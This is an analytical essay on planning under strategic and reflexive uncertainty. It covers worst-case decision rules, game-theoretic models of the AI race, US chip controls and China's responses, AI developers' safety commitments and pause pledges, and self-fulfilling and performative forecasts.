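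Ezell and colleagues have a point, because probability theory allows analysts to reason about opponents. The figure of 576,000 lives is an ordinary expected value, calculated after taking the attacker's research into account. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn. But their objection holds against the common practice of giving each attack a single probability before choosing the defence. The defender needs to compare how the attacker would react to different defences, and a single probability leaves that out.

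If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox advise her to consider every set of attack probabilities consistent with what she does know, then choose the defence whose largest expected loss across those sets is smallest. The table applies this to their example. In the last column, the attacker can research both plans and chooses A if both would work.

| Expected deaths | No research | Research on B | Research on both |
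|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare heavily for B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Prepare lightly for both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defence is the safer choice, but it results in 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing extra. Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he may then find that neither would work and give up. That seems wrong, because the attacks he abandons would have failed anyway. The chance of a successful attack is 72 percent when he can research both plans, the same as when he can research only B, and 60 percent when he can research neither.

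### The worst-case rule as a game against nature

Brown and Cox's advice is a version of the worst-case rule, which picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. In symbols, it chooses the plan *L* that achieves

min over *L* of [max over *f* of Loss(*L*, *f*)]

where *f* runs through the possible futures. An adversary who saw the plan and could bring about any of those futures would choose the one with the largest loss. The rule is therefore exactly right against him. The statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it in the 1940s, described decisions under uncertainty as a game against nature. But nature is not trying to win.

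Suppose a farmer has a field beside a river. Vegetables would earn her 100 in a normal year and lose her 20 in a flood, while pasture would earn 10 either way. Under the worst-case rule, she would choose pasture, even if the field flooded only once in a thousand years. That would be the right choice if a hostile neighbour controlled a sluice gate and would flood the field whenever she planted vegetables. But the river floods at the same rate whatever she plants, so the rule is far too pessimistic. Minimax regret works better here because it leads her to choose vegetables, for which her largest regret is 30, compared with 90 for pasture.

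Against a competitor, the worst-case rule can be misleading in another way. Two AI companies each decide whether to race or slow down, with these payoffs:

| Payoff to A, payoff to B | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Company A's worst outcome is 0 if it slows and 3 if it races, so under the worst-case rule it races. But if B can see A slow down and has time to respond, B will slow down too, because B then gets 10 by slowing and 6 by racing. A would also get 10. A company that follows the worst-case rule here is guarding against a rival that would give up 4 of its own payoff just to hurt it.

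If a company instead gets 12 by racing while the other slows, each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round A should race. The worst-case rule leads to the same choice in both cases because it uses only A's payoffs, but the right choice also depends on B's.

Researchers disagree about which table is closer to the real AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing increases several risks, makes opponents more likely to race and may bring smaller gains than its supporters expect. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable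 agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these remarks as a sign that the companies want to slow down only if their rivals do, which fits the first table. Rivals' responses to chip controls and safety commitments are better evidence, because remarks like these are easy to make.

Shan and Zhuang found that it is safer to assume an attacker is strategic, but their finding concerns an opponent who wants to do as much damage as possible. Treating a competitor that way could cause a race that both sides wanted to avoid.

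### What game theory leaves uncertain

Game theory lets analysts calculate what a rival will do instead of guessing. They write down what each side wants and knows, then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no one can gain by changing only their own. This is better than treating the rival like the weather, but there is often more than one equilibrium. In the first table above, both companies slowing down is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. If either company expects the other to race, its best reply is to race too.

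The same thing happens in more realistic models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. When this risk is low, the firms can race in equilibrium but cannot sustain joint restraint from a tied position. When it is high, they can sustain a pattern in which the leader pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up, and permanent racing is not an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but in at least one version of the model, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

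In that middle range, even a regulator who knew both firms' payoffs exactly could not calculate which equilibrium they would reach, because that depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. The regulator might be able to influence the firms' expectations, for instance by getting both to announce a slowdown on the same day.

In practice nobody knows the payoffs exactly. Ben-Haim, in *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, repeats the political scientist Michael McGinnis's point that analysts need to know preferences and beliefs to find an equilibrium, but cannot observe either directly. Theorists often handle this by assigning probabilities to the opponent's possible aims. Ben-Haim doubts that probabilities can capture real ignorance, such as that of Egypt's president Nasser in the mid-1960s, wondering how Israel would react if he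 closed the Straits of Tiran. Defenders of the theory reply that leaders need only behave as if they had done the calculations. Ben-Haim thinks this makes the theory more useful to historians explaining a decision than to someone who has to make one.

Rivals may also fail to act in their own interest, or firms may suspect that they will. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms unsure whether their rival is rational or a "crazy type" that will never stop. If they trust each other too little, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even when both are rational and would prefer to stop together. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

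*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also chose it more often when they were falling behind and less often when they were ahead. Their attitudes to risk mattered less than the state of the race. These results come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are weak evidence about companies or governments. But they suggest response rules worth testing, such as "cut safety when behind", that a planner might miss if she assumed perfectly rational rivals.

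### The AI race model and the effect of information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of the AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

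A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the equilibrium under three assumptions about what *n* teams know. In each case the safety level cannot exceed 1.

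- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose *s* = μ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader wins with *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place.

The formula for full information follows from the second-place team's choice. To overtake the leader, that team would have to cut its own safety, which would raise the chance of disaster if it won. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking is still not worth that risk to the second team. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

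Averaging over the possible capabilities of two teams gives the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns the teams are safest when they know nothing. If they already know about themselves, learning about their rivals too raises the danger in the first column and lowers it in the second, where enmity is low and skill counts for little. The common summary that more information about rivals raises the danger is therefore only partly right, even within the model. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers in 2026 know far more about their own systems,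 and they can test any model that a rival releases.

In later work, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) object to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They give the weaker side some chance of winning by luck, and vary how decisive a small lead is. When information about capabilities is public, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who discover that they are close may cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less dangerous than private information unless small leads are highly decisive.

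Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's safety matters and that each team chooses once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states wait and learn before they use a risky technology. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies the winner's advantage from nothing to winner-takes-all. Its countries choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

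For anyone designing disclosure rules, the most important criticism of the 2013 model may be that it is static. Fudenberg and Koh note that when everyone chooses once, at the same time, nobody can see a rival slow down and then do the same. In their own model firms can do this, and if each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would want to stop even if its rival's technology stood still. If firms detect a stop very slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium. Faster detection does not always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, until detection is fast enough to remove the advantage of waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add that a firm has more reason to break a slowdown if it can hide its progress until it releases a product.

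These results are compatible because they concern different information. A company that learns its rival's test scores may cut safety if they show that the race is close. If it can instead verify that its rival has stopped a large training run, it knows it can slow down without losing its position. A government could require inspections of training runs without publishing a ranking of companies' capabilities, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder to build.

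## How rivals have responded to AI policy: chip controls and safety commitments

Anyone who builds a formal model of a race has to assume how each side will respond to the other, but planners can now look at several years of actual responses. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and chip makers, Chinese companies and the Chinese government have adjusted to one rule after another. AI developers have promised to hold back dangerous models, and have had to decide what to do if their competitors go ahead.

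Both records support the premise that the main uncertainties about AI respond to plans. How much trouble a response causes depends partly on whether planners can predict it. They can include a predictable response in their model as a response rule, just as a water utility can allow for customers who use less when prices rise.

### The chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies need a licence to sell abroad. Most of its AI rules have affected Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. The main moves up to 2025 were these:

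| Date | US rule | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips sold to China that exceed limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
| October 2023 | No more test of link speed, so the rule covers the A800 and H800; licences for more than 40 other countries, to prevent resale | Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20 |
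| December 2024 | Limits on sales of the fast memory that AI chips need | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US the next day |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, though the US lets sales resume in July | Chinese regulators discourage companies from buying it |
| September 2025 | Blacklists extended to companies that listed firms own by half or more | China announces controls on rare earths ten days later |

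The US has sometimes loosened its chip controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, then announced in May that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and allies. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Like the US government, Chinese buyers therefore face strategic uncertainty about what the other side will do.

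### Chips designed to fit the limits

Nvidia's redesigns were the easiest response to foresee. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips, so a chip could pass by falling below either limit. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which computed as fast as the banned A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, under the limit of 600.

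Unlike the sea, a chip company will adapt to a threshold by designing chips that fall just under it, if the market for those chips is large. BIS could have written down in advance the response rule that, whatever the limit, Nvidia will sell the best chip it allows. An analyst using that rule would have judged each proposed limit by the best chip it still permitted instead of by the chips it banned.

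BIS closed the gap after a year, but the chips already in China kept working. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train V3, which it released in December 2024.

US officials also tried to influence Nvidia's response. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits so that China could use it for AI, she would restrict it the next day. Nvidia went ahead with the H20, which was much slower at calculation than its best chips but had enough fast memory to run trained models well. The warning was clear, but it was a poor guide to what the government would do, because the US did not restrict the H20 until 16 months later. Nvidia then took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

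### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented computers

Buyers can respond to a rule before it is issued. In August 2023, two months before BIS tightened its limits on chip exports, the *Financial Times* reported that four large Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. Open debate about a restriction gives its targets time to stock up, which delays the rule's effect.

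Officials expected smuggling too, which is why the October 2023 rule covered so many other countries. They found its scale much harder to judge. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even a planner who expects smuggling has to test a rule against both ends of that range, because the rule might work well at one end and badly at the other.

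Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. BIS had foreseen this but failed to regulate it for three years. In October 2023 it asked for public comments on whether to regulate rented computing, and the House of Representatives passed a bill on the subject in September 2024. BIS finally issued a rule in November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the rule "long-awaited".

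The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. By the usual ratings, the limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas developers use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model. Data centres that already supply more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

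The rule's drafters seem to have learned from the earlier rounds. The rule counts linked data centres as one, to prevent operators from avoiding the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several small sites. It also covers changes of use, to prevent them from buying chips for a permitted customer and later switching them to a Chinese one. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sold there will end up in China. Morrison Foerster notes that the trade expected some of these changes but not others. The firm is already advising companies on how to adjust, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers.

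### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though it is hard to say by how much. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Unnamed sources relayed this worst-case forecast a week after the rule took effect, so nobody has yet measured such a delay.

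Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed the planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5. The Business Times reports that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027, but that part of the delay came from OpenAI and Anthropic becoming better at blocking distillation. Chinese developers have used this technique to train models on answers produced by stronger American ones. Attributing the whole delay to chip controls would overstate their effect.

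*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it. This is like an attacker moving to port B when port A is well defended. OpenAI and Anthropic can protect their own models, but they cannot stop distillation unless the other companies with strong models protect theirs too.

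Z.AI has also tried to make its models more efficient. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and said that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. American critics of the chip controls had often predicted that scarcity would push Chinese engineers towards efficiency, but they could not have known which designs would work or how much computing those designs would save.

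Chinese chips are a slower alternative. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, so the controls sped up an existing policy. In June 2025, a senior US export official told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. Nvidia gains from looser rules, so it had reason to stress the loss, but officials had to expect some shift towards local suppliers from the start.

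### When the Chinese government responds

A company that loses access to a chip looks for another source of computing power, but a government can respond in a different field. China announced new export controls ten days after the US rule on subsidiaries appeared in September 2025, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The controls covered rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics), batteries and other materials. The law firm Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a Chinese spokesman presented them partly as a response to the US rule.

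American planners could have foreseen this response, the one that mattered most, but not with a model of chip policy that included only chips. China had restricted several rare earths in April of the same year, after the US raised tariffs, and its December 2024 ban on gallium came a day after a US chip rule. Even so, the US soon gave way and, according to MLex's *US delays new export control restrictions after China deal*, BIS put off the subsidiaries rule for about a year, until November 2026. China suspended its new mineral controls but, according to the law firm Pillsbury, kept the legal framework, so it could bring them back.

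The Chinese response to the H20 was harder to predict. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, defended renewed sales by saying that the US wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Within weeks, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and were urging companies not to buy the chip. The *Financial Times* reported that some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. Chinese companies would generally take any chips they could get, but their government would not, contrary to what much of the debate in Washington had assumed.

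In October 2026 China proposed controls on its own AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps and websites, and the controls would not apply to technology already public. According to Rong's Chinese-language article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a model would be restricted if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best.

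The evidence is mixed on whether the draft is a reply to the chip controls. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes it as routine and not aimed at any country. Rong sees it largely as a reaction to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. They also restricted transfers of staff abroad without approval, according to The Jerusalem Post.

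Before the draft appeared, an analyst could have expected some kind of control without knowing how strict it would be. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June onwards about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, and Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) covered them in July, when the options ranged from light registration to keeping the strongest models in China. One response to the draft is also easy to guess. Because the draft exempts public technology, a developer that wants foreign customers to run its best model on their own computers can publish it openly.

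The US remote-access rule came a month after the Chinese draft. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) cites a warning from the trade expert Wendy Cutler that Washington might soon retaliate with its own restrictions. But the US had been considering the rule since 2023, so the order of events is weak evidence of retaliation. Inferring how rivals respond from dates alone risks counting coincidences as responses.

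### Why the race is not symmetric

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a forum of about 80 people from government, research and industry, where panelists warned against viewing US-Chinese competition as a simple or symmetric race. They said American companies tend to emphasise frontier breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy gives more weight to spreading AI through existing industries. In the simple racing games, by contrast, both players choose between the same two actions and want the same prize.

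If that is right, Chinese policy may depend less on how fast American laboratories advance than the racing games imply. An American slowdown might have little effect on Chinese factories' use of AI, whether or not Chinese laboratories slowed down too. Chip controls could still affect both goals, since companies need chips to train models and to run them. The United States can restrict chips and China can restrict minerals, so planners should not expect each government to copy the other's last move.

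The panelists thought that different strategies and poor information could make the US and China misread each other, and they did not conclude that the US could ignore China. Chinese government officials also have differing priorities, and companies such as Moonshot have their own. Under a single response rule for China as a whole, the country would either have bought the H20 or refused it, but companies wanted to buy it and regulators told them not to.

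### If-then commitments and the rival clause

AI developers face a similar problem with one another. Several have made if-then commitments, promises to take a stated safety measure if a stated capability or event appears. A company might promise that if tests show its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has added safeguards against that use. The company chooses the capability and the safeguards in advance, then tests each new model. These commitments resemble an adaptive plan, with a test result as the signpost.

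Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds such triggers in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies contain firm promises to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, and they name who decides. But he notes a clause that would let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but it would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

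The usual argument for the clause is that once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one adds little danger. Whether this is true depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 5 percent chance of a disaster. If the disaster would come from criminals who can already use that model, a second model that offers them the same help adds almost no risk. But if each model has its own 5 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the second nearly doubles the total risk, to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. A clause limited to misuse would therefore be easier to defend than one that covered every kind of danger.

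One company's clause can also trigger another's. If company A may relax when B does, and B may relax when C does, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all three. Because developers keep much of their progress secret, one could also start this chain by wrongly believing that another has gone ahead. Mengesha sees some merit in Anthropic's clause because it publicly tells others how the company might respond, but he still counts it as a relaxation of the company's promises. He recommends that developers file their planned responses to dangerous events with a public registry.

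### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Governments had also been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and some safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a hostile state, might be beyond any single company.

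The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leading firm can also pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but firms in the model know who is ahead. Two real companies that are nearly level could each believe the other was leading, so neither would pause.

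Critics answered that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, which is when Anthropic no longer intended to keep it. Dropping the promise also gave those competitors less reason to hold back. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told *Time* magazine that he understood the change but worried about the loss of clear thresholds, because danger might then rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

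The disagreement is about what would happen after a pause. If another company reached the same point a few weeks later, Anthropic would have given up its influence and gained very little. If its pause led others to slow down or a government to act, the gain could be large. No leading developer has tried a long pause, so neither side has much evidence.

Outsiders had good reason to expect the change. Anthropic's policy had included a clause about rivals for more than a year, and in almost any model of a race, pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage. A government that had built its plans on Anthropic's promise would have been treating a strategic uncertainty as a fixed fact.

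### The White House accord and proposals for shared limits

If companies relax their safeguards because they fear their rivals, one remedy is for all of them to accept the same duties at once. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

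Every signatory to the accord pays for an audit, so auditing puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others and they have one less reason to skimp. The accord does much less to reduce the pressure to race. As Mascellino describes them, its four layers require companies to find and fix problems but do not name a capability at which everyone must stop. The accord creates no legal duties, and no Chinese developer signed it. Basu (2026) calls it industry self-regulation in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was only "a start".

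Since then, people at the leading companies have proposed shared limits that come closer to a joint if-then commitment. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only once their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. He proposed basing the limits partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's results on that measure and offering to work on shared ones, though he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, his proposals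 include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

These proposals fit Anthropic's argument in February because a shared limit would not require one company to stop alone. They would also make each company's restraint depend on checking that the others comply. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to its own risk staff's.

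Rivalry also makes it harder for developers to check on one another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A competitor deciding whether to keep to a shared limit would have to trust METR on much of what it found.

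## Reflexive uncertainty: plans and forecasts that change what they describe

The companies and governments in the dispute over chips were all watching one another, but a forecast can also change events when nobody is trying to outguess anyone else. If a radio station warns of heavy traffic on the motorway, some drivers take another road and the motorway may stay clear. These drivers only want to get home and don't care what the station does next.

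The traffic is an example of reflexive uncertainty. Let *F* be the announced chance of an event *Y*. The uncertainty is reflexive if P(*Y* | announce *F*) changes with *F*. It requires only people who believe the forecast or act on it, not an opponent. Strategic and reflexive uncertainty can occur together, as when a terrorist reads a defender's risk ranking and avoids the target at the top. Writers have stretched the idea of reflexivity a long way, which Grunberg (1986) complained about in *Predictability and Reflexivity*. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum applied it to a gun's fire-control system, which predicts that a shell will miss and then corrects the aim.

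### Forecasts that cause or prevent what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose customers hear that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, it does fail, which probably convinces them that the rumor was true from the start. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), Merton reserved the term for beliefs that were false at first and became true because people acted on them.

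Economists worried earlier about the opposite case, in which a public forecast defeats itself. If farmers hear that wheat will be expensive next year, they may plant so much that the price falls. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate back to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, in which he argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can defeat themselves in this way.

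A forecast's accuracy can be a poor guide to its value when people act on it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two kinds of model that hospitals use. One predicts which patients will die. Doctors may respond to a high score by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. The other predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff give those patients extra care, and many of them stay well. If hospitals judged the models only by how often their predictions came true, the first would look better than the second, even if the first had caused deaths and the second had prevented relapses.

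### The fixed-point results of 1954

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance *F* of a shortage of AI chips next year. Buyers who expect a shortage order extra chips, which makes one more likely, so the true chance is 0.2 + 0.6*F*. If the forecaster announces 0.9, the true chance is 0.74 and the forecast was too high. A correct forecast has to satisfy

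*F* = 0.2 + 0.6*F*

which gives *F* = 0.5. The forecaster could also get there by trial and error, if buyers react in the same way every year. After announcing 0.9 and seeing 0.74, she announces 0.74 and gets 0.644, then announces 0.644 and gets about 0.586. Each revision removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to 0.5.

The general result holds for far more complicated reactions. On a graph with the announced chance along the bottom and the true chance up the side, forecasts are correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal, where the two are equal. At an announced chance of 0 the curve can't be below the diagonal, because no chance is less than 0, and at 1 it can't be above the diagonal, because no chance is more than 1. An unbroken curve that starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it has to meet it somewhere. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem,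 which both papers used.

Simon applied it to elections, where a published poll can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind. Grunberg and Modigliani applied it to the price of a commodity. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises their model as *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the published price forecast and *p* is the price after suppliers react to it. If *R* is continuous and bounded, at least one possible forecast will come true even after suppliers react. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of public forecasting are the same as those of private forecasting.

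That is rather optimistic. To calculate the correct forecast, the forecaster must know *R*, including how far suppliers will believe her, and Palacio-Vera points out that she may never learn this. In the chip example, if only half the buyers believed the forecast, the true chance might be 0.2 + 0.3*F*, and the correct forecast would be about 0.29 instead of 0.5. The continuity condition also hides problems. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in otherwise well-behaved economies a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

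Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a crowded road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. He finds that with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even where a private one would have been wrong, because the announcement determines what people do. The forecaster's main problem is then whether people will believe her. If they do, she could announce either a bank run or a quiet day and be right, so a correct forecast is little evidence that she understood the bank.

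### A reaction with no correct forecast

The 1954 argument fails if the curve has a gap. Suppose a government will impose emergency controls on AI if the official forecast puts the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack at 50 percent or more. The true chance is 80 percent without controls and 10 percent with them. Any forecast below 50 percent is too low, because the government does not act and the chance stays at 80 percent. Any forecast of 50 percent or more is too high, because the controls reduce the chance to 10 percent. No published forecast can be correct, however well the forecaster understands the attackers and the government.

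In a starker example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), an event is certain if its forecast probability is below one half and impossible otherwise. A forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake therefore alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

Gaps like this are most likely when one powerful reader has a fixed trigger. If thousands of companies react at thousands of different levels, each company's behaviour jumps but the total changes almost smoothly, so some forecast will be very nearly correct. A government that uses a forecast as the signpost in an adaptive plan creates the gap itself, a risk it would not face if the signpost were a tide gauge.

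### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues, writing about machine learning, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to a model that has stopped working is to retrain it on newer data. When predictions are performative, retraining is like revising the chip forecast each year, because the new data partly reflect the old model's effects.

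In their framework, *D*(θ) is the distribution of outcomes when the forecaster uses model θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is measured on the data that result from its own use.

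Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the world reacts. It limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move for a given change in the model. γ and β describe the penalty for errors. A high γ means the penalty curves sharply around its lowest point, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. For a simple forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the chip example ε is 0.6, which is why the revisions settled down.

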